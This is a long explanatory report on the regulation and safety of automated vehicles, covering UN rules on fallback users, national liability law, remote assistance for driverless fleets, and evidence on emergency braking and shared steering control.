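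In April, SAE International proposed a correction to draft guidance that had implied an ADSF-2 could meet a lower standard of stopping than the other class. In SAE's version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), both classes must aim to stop in a safe place and in line with traffic rules after leaving their operating conditions. The class depends on whether the design needs an occupant to act, and SAE pointed out that a vehicle with an ADSF-2 may well have people in it.

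The overall standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide to the drafts. The manufacturer makes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets this standard, and an authority or other assessor examines it. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

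A rule that covers both motorway lorries and town shuttles needs this flexibility. For the fallback user, though, more then depends on what each manufacturer proposes and how hard the assessor questions it. One welcome piece of draft guidance is that tests of user behaviour should include people with the same range of skills as real users, not just engineers.

### Checking that the person is ready

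An ADSF-1 must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. The regulation's term for this is "suitably engaged", and the conditions are in paragraph 6.2.2.3.8.1. The adopted version appears to require contact with the steering wheel, since later proposals would replace that requirement, and it also has a condition on gaze.

The person must have looked at "the driving task relevant area". Earlier drafts had "a" instead of "the", which could have suggested that looking at any one relevant spot was enough. ETSC, the Netherlands, Britain and Canada proposed the change in April. In their explanation, published in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they treat the area as a set of zones: the windscreen, the left and right windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. The person may need to have looked at one zone or several, depending on the feature and the traffic.

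That list surprisingly includes the instrument display, which Regulation 171 excludes for supervised systems. The difference makes some sense, because someone who has just put down a book needs to check their speed and which system is active. But a system that accepted a look at the instruments alone would hand control to someone who had not yet seen the road.

Regulation 157 has a similar check. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head mainly towards the driving task. These checks establish where drivers are looking, but drivers may need longer to work out what the traffic is doing.

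Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC evidently think the new rules need tightening. In September and October 2026, before Regulation 185 had even taken effect, they submitted a series of proposals that GlobalAutoRegs summarises:

- The person would have to be physically able to operate the controls, and to have responded appropriately to the handover. This would replace mere contact with the wheel.
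- Warnings would use more than one sense, and would escalate if the person was slow to re-engage.
- The system would give up control gradually as the person took it, and could take control back if the car began to respond unsafely.
- If time ran out and the person was still not suitably engaged, the system would cancel the handover and make a safe stop.
- If there was too little time for a handover in the first place, the system would go straight to a safe stop.

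Several of these proposals deal with the person who responds badly, for example by grabbing the wheel without understanding why the alarm went off. A rule about people who fail to respond at all doesn't cover that case. The last proposal is the most important because it would stop a manufacturer from relying on an unprepared person to handle an emergency.

The same group wants the vehicle's entertainment to stop when a handover begins. Regulation 157 has required this of on-board displays since 2021, and on this point the older, narrower regulation seems to protect the fallback user better. The proposals also refer to the time available for a transition but do not set a number of seconds.

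A new UN working group will carry out this second phase. Its first meeting is due to open in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and it has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. The guidance document, which explains how to interpret the rules and what evidence to provide, could be adopted in March 2027.

### When the new rules take effect

The United Nations (2026) sent countries the text of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation will take effect when the six-month objection period ends, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object. Manufacturers will then be able to seek approvals under it.

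Global Technical Regulation 26 has no such date, because it does not bind anyone directly. Countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start their own process for incorporating all or part of it, and any that decide they cannot must tell WP.29 why (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global*, 2026). NHTSA has since begun updating its voluntary US guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. The same technical requirements may therefore be binding in Europe and Japan, stricter in China and voluntary in the United States.

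### Who answers for the driving

UN approval rules set the requirements for the car, but UNECE left the rules on what the driver may do to national traffic law, and legislators have taken different approaches.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017, before any Level 3 car was on sale. Under section 1a, a person who activates an automated driving function and uses it to control the car is still the driver, even when not steering. Section 1b allows drivers to turn their attention away from the traffic and the controls, but they must remain alert enough to take over without delay. They must do so when the system asks them to, or when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

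The second duty is awkward because a driver who is allowed to read a book cannot also watch for subtle problems. "Obvious" therefore has to mean something a driver would notice while reading, such as a burst tyre or other motorists sounding their horns. A court could still interpret the word more broadly after a bad crash, and the driver would only learn of that interpretation then.

The Act protects victims separately. The vehicle's keeper is liable without fault, and where an automated function caused the damage, the liability limit for deaths and injuries doubles from €5 million to €10 million. The driver is presumed to be at fault but can rebut that presumption, for instance by showing they used the system as intended and received no takeover request. Insurers can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

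Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it while an authorised feature does the driving. That person generally commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, that is a matter for the regulator and the "authorised self-driving entity", the company that the Act makes responsible.

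The immunity has several limits:

- It ends when the transition period after a takeover request runs out, whether or not the person has taken over.
- It covers the driving only. The user-in-charge still answers for matters such as insurance, roadworthiness and children's seat belts.
- The person has to hold a licence and be fit to drive, so a user-in-charge can't be drunk.

Suppose a car drives itself into a stationary van without issuing a request to take over. In Britain, prosecutors could not charge the user-in-charge with careless driving, but in Germany they could at least ask whether the driver had ignored something obvious. Now suppose the car issued the request, the transition period passed, and the person was still looking for their glasses when the car hit the van. The British immunity would have ended, and the person could be prosecuted like an ordinary driver. Liability therefore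 depends heavily on the length of the transition period, which the Act leaves to the requirements for each authorisation.

The immunity does not yet protect anyone. The British government announced in 2025 that it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* supports the principle behind the British law. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, says responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. It also wants the fallback user's role to be the same across legal systems. At present, a person who drove the same car from Munich to Manchester would do the same things in the driver's seat throughout, but their legal duties would change from country to country.

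### What manufacturers have sold

Very few people have had the chance to use these systems. Honda introduced the first, a traffic-jam system in the Legend saloon, in March 2021. It made 100 of the cars and offered them only for lease, in Japan. The system could activate below about 30 km/h and drive at up to about 50 km/h.

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, for the S-Class and the electric EQS, and later brought it to Nevada and California. BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series, which also works in the dark. In China, the industry ministry granted its first two Level 3 permits in December 2025. Selected companies operate those cars in a trial, only on designated roads, so the permits did not make Level 3 available to ordinary buyers.

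| System | Where | Maximum speed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Japan | About 50 km/h | Legend no longer in production |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Germany, Nevada, California | 60 km/h at first, later 95 km/h in Germany; 40 mph in the US | Left out of the revised S-Class |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany | 60 km/h | Reportedly dropped from the revised 7 Series |
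| Changan Deepal SL03 | Chongqing | 50 km/h | Permit for a trial |
| BAIC Arcfox Alpha S | Beijing | 80 km/h | Permit for a trial |

Drive Pilot remained a narrow product even after its higher German speed limit became available in 2025. Above 60 km/h, the car had to stay in the right-hand lane and follow another vehicle.

In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz decided to leave Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, because few customers wanted it and it was expensive. It turned instead to a supervised system that also works in cities. According to German press reports soon afterwards, BMW made the same choice for the 7 Series. Cars already on the road keep their systems, but few or no new cars with Level 3 systems appear to be on sale in Europe in late 2026. General Motors, however, plans to offer eyes-off motorway driving in America from 2028.

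These withdrawals are evidence about demand and cost, but they provide almost no evidence about safety, because so few cars covered so little distance at such low speeds. They also weaken the argument about saving time. Owners paid several thousand euros for a system that works only in motorway queues in decent weather, so it only occasionally saves most of them a few minutes.

### Inattention combined with an urgent duty

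Critics of Level 3 object that it encourages the person to stop paying attention, then requires them to act quickly at a moment they did not choose. The request is most likely to come when the road has become difficult, because that is when a system tends to leave its operating conditions. The better the system is, the less practice the person gets. The FIA warns against underestimating what such systems demand of their users.

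Makers reply that the duty is much less urgent than it looks, because the fallback user's job is to take over a car that is driving normally, not to prevent collisions. If the user doesn't take over, the car stops. Regulation 157 requires the system to avoid any reasonably foreseeable and preventable crash, and to brake or swerve by itself when one is imminent. Its original text requires sensors that reach at least 46 metres ahead, which a car at 60 km/h covers in under three seconds. No system could wait ten seconds for a person to deal with an obstacle that came into view at that distance.

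This is a good reply in a traffic jam, where all the vehicles are slow and a car that stops in its lane is more a nuisance than a danger. It works less well at 130 km/h, where a stationary car in a live lane can kill people. A safe stop at that speed depends on reaching the hard shoulder, which may be absent or full, so it matters much more that the person responds. Ten seconds must then be enough for them to look up and understand fast traffic, but the time people need varies with what they were doing and how complicated the scene is.

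The reply also depends on the takeover making things safer. A driver who is startled awake and pulls the wheel may turn a gentle stop into a crash, and the checks on hands and gaze might not catch this. The proposals to let the system cancel a handover or take back control are meant to address this risk.

Yet those proposals put makers of Level 3 systems in a difficult position. Each proposal relies on the car's ability to stop safely by itself, and the more reliably the car can do that, the less it needs a fallback user.

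## The case for no human monitor on board

Companies that run driverless taxis and lorries, such as Waymo, Zoox and Aurora, have no fallback user and rely on the vehicle to stop safely by itself. Waymo attributes its choice to video it saw when it was still a project inside Google.

### Google's trial with its own employees

Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) recounts how Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project in autumn 2012. The volunteers drove onto the motorway themselves, settled into one lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time, ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so and knew a camera was filming them.

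Google's test users liked the system, and one woman said she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after her commute. But they broke their promise to pay attention, and one turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) describes footage of users napping, putting on make-up and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph. The Gulf Times version of the story dates the filmed tests to 2013 and quotes John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, who said people found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". The company abandoned handovers to the driver a couple of days after the nap.

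Google had considered ways of keeping drivers engaged, but suspected that getting bored or tired people to pay attention was as hard as getting a car to drive itself. It also wanted to carry people who cannot drive, which ruled out any design that relies on a fallback user.

The trial is good evidence that instructions, a signature and a passive camera do not keep people watching, but weaker evidence against the supervised systems now on sale. Google did not say how many volunteers lapsed or how often, and did not mention any warnings to drivers who looked away. The volunteers might have behaved differently in a car that warned inattentive drivers and then locked them out of the automated system.

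### Proving that the car needs no rescue

To remove the human monitor, the maker has to prove that the software is safe on its own. Miles driven under supervision can make the software look safer than it is, because they measure the software and the supervisor together. Waymo separated the two by replaying its test drivers' interventions in simulation and counting only those where the car would have done the wrong thing. According to Robohub, the last figure Waymo published before its first driverless pilot was 83,000 miles between such interventions. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would need about 48 of them a week.

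*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company examines a vehicle in most detail before removing the trained operator, because the operator is a protection against risk. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a moving car has no refresh button.

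Waymo also rejects Tesla's approach of improving a supervised system until it needs no supervisor. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* reports that Waymo calls this a "false summit". Tesla can reply that millions of customers' cars encounter rare situations that a few thousand taxis may not encounter for years. Both arguments have some force, since customers' cars are a good source of rare events, but their data do not show what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

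It takes a long time to prove that a car is safe by driving it without incident. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that at the deployment rates of the time, Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show that it was as safe as the average human driver. Larger fleets shorten that time, and Waymo had passed 270 million driverless miles by the end of June (Waymo, 2026). However, a new company starts with no miles, and miles driven before a major software change are weaker evidence of how safe the car is afterward. Regulators therefore need other evidence before companies deploy the cars.

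### Monitors in the passenger seat and in a following car

Some companies remove the supervisor in stages. When Tesla started its taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, employees rode in the front passenger seat. In early 2026 it began giving some rides without an employee in the car, and observers saw other Teslas following those cars.

A monitor in the passenger seat supervises the car much as the driver of a supervised system does, but is less able to intervene. The monitor may be able to stop the car but cannot easily steer it around an obstacle. Staff in a following car can help passengers or move a stranded vehicle, but would usually be too late to prevent a crash. These arrangements are reasonable for a trial, as long as the company does not present the results as evidence of how the car performs unsupervised.

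The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows an "on-board operator" to switch the automated driving system (ADS) on or off, request a safe stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary. The ADS must do all the driving.

### What takes the supervisor's place

The same regulation requires the vehicle to take over many of a driver's jobs. It must diagnose its own faults and assess whether it can still perform the whole driving task. If it can't, or if it reaches the edge of its operating conditions, it must slow down and stop in the safest place available. The normal braking limit is the same as in UN Regulation 157, so a car braking within it from 50 km/h would need at least 24 metres to stop. The vehicle may leave the safe stop only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone.

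These duties depend on redundancy, because a vehicle with a single computer could not stop safely after that computer failed. Waymo says its cars have duplicate computing, sensors and software. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also describes several kinds of sensor as indispensable. Low sun could blind ten cameras facing the same way, but it doesn't affect radar.

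The European Commission avoids Google's handover problem by restricting when control can change. A fully automated vehicle with a driver's seat may switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill, so no one has to take over while it is moving.

A stopped car can still obstruct traffic. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo reported two cases in which emergency workers switched off the automated driving and moved a car themselves. Remote staff can serve many cars when problems arise independently, but a power cut, flood or network failure can affect a whole fleet at once.

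### How one request for remote assistance works

Remote assistance is advice from staff elsewhere, who do not drive the vehicle continuously. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the company's later letter to the US Senate describe a request in enough detail to follow it from start to finish:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones that could be closing either of two lanes. It sends a question and continues to drive, slow down or wait.
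2. Waymo's system assigns the question to an available agent with the right certificate for that type of request.
3. The agent sees live video from the outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The agent answers. This may mean confirming which lane the cones close, telling the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, proposing a path.
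5. The software compares the answer with what the sensors now detect, and then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter the proposed path.
6. The agent returns to the pool. If the car still can't continue, roadside staff come and collect it.

The exchange between the car and the agent takes seconds on average, and Waymo says in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the problem before the agent replies.

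In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes from a distance. Delay matters much more, because the picture reaches the driver late and the command reaches the car later still. A delay of a quarter of a second each way adds about seven metres to the distance a car at 50 km/h travels before it responds to the remote driver. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends remote assistance, says that the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide use remote driving.

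### When the advice is wrong

A case in Austin shows the limits of step 5. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

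A month earlier, Waymo had told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 cars to update their software after similar incidents. This time, though, the car acted correctly until a person instructed it to do otherwise. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Companies say that their software will reject dangerous advice. This is plausible when the software can detect the danger itself, such as a cyclist in the way. It is much less plausible when the car requested advice because its software couldn't interpret the situation, since the software then has no reliable information to check the advice against. A sensible precaution would be to require a second opinion before a car leaves a stop that may be legally required.

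### What companies told the Senate

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask about their remote staff. The following account draws on their replies, collected by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), and on answers to follow-up questions in the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Where remote staff work | The most they can do | One-way delay |
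|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Advise | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | Not given |
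| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Propose a path; move a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla's staff have the greatest powers. As a last resort, they may take direct control of a car moving at no more than 2 mph, for example to get it out of a dangerous position without waiting for someone to arrive. Waymo has a narrower tool, with which a specially trained agent could prompt a stopped car to creep from a fast road onto the hard shoulder at fixed steering angles. By February, Waymo had used it only in training. Tesla did not disclose its figures for delay, which matters most when staff control the car directly.

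Only Waymo said how many remote agents it has. About 70 are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Half of its agents are in the Philippines. The agents there must hold a Philippine driving licence, speak good English and learn the road rules of the places they assist. A team based entirely in the United States handles the most complex work, including collisions and dealings with the police. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

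Markey objects to the overseas centres because of delay, foreign driving licences and security. Delay is a weak objection to remote assistance, because an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to an exchange that takes several seconds, and the car is meant to avoid collisions without help. The licence objection is more serious, because an agent who interprets road signs and signals ought to know the rules behind them. But a US licence does not guarantee sound judgement, and the agent who misjudged the school bus was in Michigan.

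Markey warned in Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026) that hostile actors could physically take over an overseas centre and gain almost as much control as a driver over thousands of vehicles. Waymo's design should limit the damage, since agents cannot steer and the car can refuse a path they propose. Intruders could still strand cars or give false answers to questions like the one about the bus.

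### Whether remote staff are a hidden supervisor

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Markey's office argues that if they need it often, the cars still rely heavily on people and the companies' claims of autonomy are misleading. On this view, the companies have only moved the supervisor from the driver's seat to an office, out of public view.

Waymo replies in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents do not continuously watch any vehicle. They wait for questions, and the car keeps driving while they answer. Aurora adds that a lorry should remain safe if nobody responds, because it can pull off the motorway by itself. Zoox says its staff do monitor the fleet, but are not "in the loop" until a vehicle requests input.

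Waymo's own figures support part of its reply. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the company gives about 400,000 rides a week. That is less than two minutes of staff time per ride, even before subtracting breaks between requests and time spent on collisions, so staff cannot be watching every ride from beginning to end. But that is enough time for several short answers per ride, so they could still be helping often.

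The driver of a supervised system has to notice what the software has missed, while a remote agent normally learns of a problem only when the software has detected that it needs help. If the software makes a mistake without detecting a problem, no one will correct it. Remote staff are therefore less of a hidden supervisor than Markey suggests, and safety depends more heavily on the software.

Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of performance because most of them resolve themselves. That is a fair point, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's plan, and Waymo declined to answer that too, citing trade secrets. Motional gave a partial answer, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. These figures show progress on one problem but not how often people step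 in overall. The most useful public figure would be how many times per 1,000 miles advice changed what a vehicle did.

### What a driverless design has to disclose

Regulators need a safety case, an argument that the vehicle is safe, because no driver is there to compensate for what the manufacturer overlooked. The American standard UL 4600, quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, requires this argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given use in a given environment. A safety case for driving in Phoenix in dry weather therefore does not cover driving in Boston in snow.

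Waymo published its method in *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) and its twelve criteria for readiness in *Safe to Deploy* (2025). It applies the criteria before it makes major software updates, enters new areas or introduces new vehicles, and then compares its predictions with what happens on the road. Waymo also had TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audit its safety case management and remote assistance programmes (Waymo, 2025). The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and spent several days observing remote operations. They found that both programmes followed best practice, which an industry consortium had partly defined.

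An audit of this kind shows that a company follows a respectable process, but not that the resulting car is safe enough. Establishing that would require someone independent to challenge the evidence and the safety threshold. A regulator has an advantage over a hired auditor in doing this because it can refuse permission.

Police and rescuers need to know how to stop, open and move a vehicle when there is no driver to ask. Waymo's 32-page guide for them includes a telephone number and pictures showing how to disable automated driving, according to TechYes (2024). Online training offered with the Governors Highway Safety Association covers freeing passengers and disconnecting the battery.

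These instructions have to work under pressure. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who needed to move a Waymo car during a shooting in Austin. He got into the front seat after about 30 seconds, then took nearly a minute, while in contact with the company, to switch off the automated driving and move the car to a garage. The whole episode lasted under three minutes, which would be a long delay for an ambulance trying to get past.

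Passengers need much less information than a fallback user, but they need to know why the car has stopped, how to get help and how to get out. An undated Waymo presentation shows screens that highlight the reason for a stop. In the EU, passengers must have a control for requesting a safe stop, and they must be able to get out once the vehicle is stationary. If the design includes remote staff, passengers must be able to call them by video and audio.

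### Signals to people outside

A car without a driver has nobody to nod to pedestrians, so researchers have tested displays on the outside of the car. In a virtual-reality experiment by de Clercq and colleagues (2019), 28 people pressed a button whenever they felt safe to cross. They felt safer when yielding cars had a display than when they had none, and they found a written message the least ambiguous. Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a display is wrong. Some participants who had learned to trust the display stepped out when it signalled that they could cross, although the car was not stopping.

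The second result is a good reason to be cautious about any message that tells people to cross. The car cannot guarantee that a vehicle in the next lane will stop, and two pedestrians may both think the message is for them. Slowing down early and visibly conveys much the same information without telling anyone to cross.

A marker lamp signals only that an ADS is driving. SAE International recommended turquoise in 2019, a colour no other vehicle light uses, and Mercedes-Benz obtained permission in late 2023 to use such lamps in California and Nevada. Supporters say the lamps let police distinguish a driver who is lawfully reading from one who is breaking the law. Opponents fear that other drivers will cut in front of a car they know will brake, and point out that the lamp does not show pedestrians whether the car will stop.

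The lamp is most useful on private cars that people sometimes drive themselves, because a taxi with nobody in front is already visibly driving itself. The European Commission requires that police be able to tell which mode such a dual-purpose vehicle is in, but does not prescribe a lamp. Turquoise also has to be reserved for unsupervised systems. Some Chinese carmakers have put turquoise lamps on cars with supervised systems, so police could think that a driver who must watch the road is allowed to look away.

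### Rules in Europe, Britain and the United States

The four sets of rules differ mainly in whether anyone has to approve the vehicle, the company operating it, or both.

| | Permission needed | Main responsible party | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Type approval, plus national rules on operation | Manufacturer, for the approved system | May not drive |
| Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | Authorisation of the vehicle and a licence for its operator | Authorised company for the driving, licensed operator for oversight | Work under the licensed operator |
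| California | State permits | Permit holder | Need training under state rules |
| US federal | None if the vehicle meets existing standards, otherwise an exemption | Manufacturer | No general standard |

In the EU, the manufacturer must show that its vehicle adds no risk compared with a manually driven vehicle in a similar service, and must write an operating manual that covers owners, passengers, operators, remote staff and public authorities. The vehicle must record every request to a remote operator and every input the operator sends back. European authorities could therefore obtain the kind of data that American companies refused to give Markey, but the regulation does not require anyone to publish it.

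EU law limits fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* prepared the way for lifting that limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may travel at up to 30 km/h, and the manufacturer alone is responsible for meeting the parking requirements, even if another company runs the car park. Driverless taxis remain under the limit, so a single-type fleet the size of Waymo's in America would take about two years to register.

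Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the maker's role from the operator's. For a journey with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. This duty could require more than the American practice of waiting for a car to request help, because a car that fails to detect its own problem will not send a request. The operator must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. Companies must also name an individual responsible for the information they give the regulator, and withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime.

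California requires companies to get permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles to test and deploy driverless vehicles, and separate permission from its utilities commission to carry passengers. Companies must give police and rescuers a plan for dealing with the vehicles, and Nuro says the department reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits. Passenger services also need a safety plan, and Waymo sought approval of an updated one in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026).

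A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Companies must also provide an emergency telephone line and a way to speak to someone through the vehicle. When officials close off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

Federal law regulates driverless operation much less. A car with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors can meet the ordinary safety standards whether or not anyone sits behind the wheel, so Waymo's Jaguars need no exemption. Zoox's taxi has no manual controls, and NHTSA gave the company an exemption for demonstrations that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. Oddly, federal conditions on remote staff therefore depend on whether the car has a steering wheel.

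Ordinary exemptions cover at most 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer per year. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before the House in early 2026, would raise the limit to 90,000 and require manufacturers to have a safety case. That would be a reasonable exchange if NHTSA had the staff and power to reject a bad safety case. Markey's office also wants federal benchmarks for remote assistance, and the school bus case suggests that these should cover the accuracy of assistants' answers as well as their speed.

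## The case for keeping the driver at the controls

When Google's volunteers stopped watching the road, the company took the driver out of the design. The opposite solution is to keep the driver driving. On this view, a person should either drive or be released from driving, and carmakers should avoid building cars that steer themselves while a person supervises. When a person drives, software serves as a backup that brakes when the driver is about to hit something or helps with the steering without taking it over.

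Much of the reasoning comes from *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants by Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge asked what remains for human operators to do once a computer runs the process.

### Bainbridge's argument

The argument has seven steps:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever is left, often with little support.
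2. The leftovers include checking that the automation works and taking over when it doesn't.
3. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again.
4. Taking over also requires a feel for what the process is doing, and this takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it.
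5. The need to take over usually arises when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual just when they have less.
6. Monitoring is no easier. Even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
7. The plant installed the automation because it does the job better than the operator, who must now judge whether it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

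Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves people with a task that only someone actively controlling the process could do.

The points about skill apply at least as strongly to cars. Bainbridge recommended that operators spend part of each shift in hands-on control or, failing that, practice on a simulator, whereas car owners normally get only a manual. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which later generations of operators would not have. Someone who learns to drive in a car that steers itself would be in the same position as those later operators.

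The points about monitoring apply less well to driving. Much more happens on a road than on a dial that hardly moves, and many car journeys take less than half an hour. A driver can also see that the car is heading for a barrier without understanding the software.

The argument also doesn't favour manual driving over full automation. Bainbridge would let a process shut down automatically if it could do so simply and cheaply, and considered a reliable automatic response essential for failures that develop within a few seconds. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought the process should not be built. A driverless taxi that reliably brings itself to a safe stop could meet this standard, but a hands-off car that needs its driver to catch a mistake within two seconds does not.

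ETSC similarly objects that the UN amendments on hands-off driving create a "grey zone" in which the driver has less to do but is responsible for everything the car does. Frank Mütze called it "a recipe for disaster" to have people monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second.

### Automatic emergency braking

Emergency braking is the clearest example of assistance as a backup. The system detects an imminent collision and brakes if the driver has not. It does not reduce the driver's practice, and if it fails to act, an attentive driver is no worse off than without it.

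The best evidence on its effects comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) linked equipment records from nine carmakers to police reports from 16 states. The linked data covered 7.7 million vehicles involved in crashes, 2.1 million of them in crashes relevant to the features studied.

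The researchers did not know how far each car had travelled, so they estimated exposure from the number of crashes that a feature could not affect. Suppose cars without emergency braking have 100 front-to-rear crashes for every 100 of these control crashes, and cars with it have 51. The estimated reduction is then 49%. The study also adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

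| Equipment | Type of crash | All crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Front-to-rear | 49.1% fewer | 55.3% fewer | 41.8% fewer |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | One vehicle striking a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% fewer (injury crashes only) | 7.9% fewer | 10.0% fewer |
| Lane warning and lane keeping | One vehicle leaving the road | 5.3% fewer | 9.2% fewer | No significant change |
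| Lane warning, keeping and centring | One vehicle leaving the road | 4.4% fewer | 10.6% fewer | About 12% fewer |

The reduction in front-to-rear crashes is very large for a feature that rarely intervenes, and it has grown from 45.5% in cars of model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% in those of 2021–2023. The feature protects pedestrians and cyclists much less, so they still depend mainly on the driver.

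These figures support ETSC's argument that a supervised system must show a benefit of its own, since emergency braking already prevents about half of front-to-rear crashes. They do not show that supervised systems are worse, because cars with such systems usually have emergency braking too.

New EU cars must have emergency braking, but it is uncertain whether new American cars will have to. NHTSA issued a standard in May 2024 with a deadline of September 2029. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* in April that litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure when, or in what form, the standard would take effect.

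### Sharing the steering wheel

Steering is harder to leave to a backup system because it is continuous. The mildest form of support acts only when the car nears a lane marking, nudging it back. A stronger form helps all the time, but only while the driver is also steering, and fades out if the driver lets go. With either form, the driver keeps making the small corrections that maintain skill and awareness.

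In haptic shared control, the driver and the system both apply force to the wheel. In a simple version, the system's force is proportional to the gap between the car's actual path and the path the system prefers:

system's force = authority × gap

The wheel responds to the sum of the system's force and the driver's. A driver who disagrees with the system immediately feels a pull and can yield to it or push through it. It is hard to choose how much authority the system should have. If its authority is low, the driver can easily overrule it, but it can do little for someone who has fallen asleep. If its authority is high, the car holds its lane well, but the driver has to turn the wheel forcefully to avoid a pothole.

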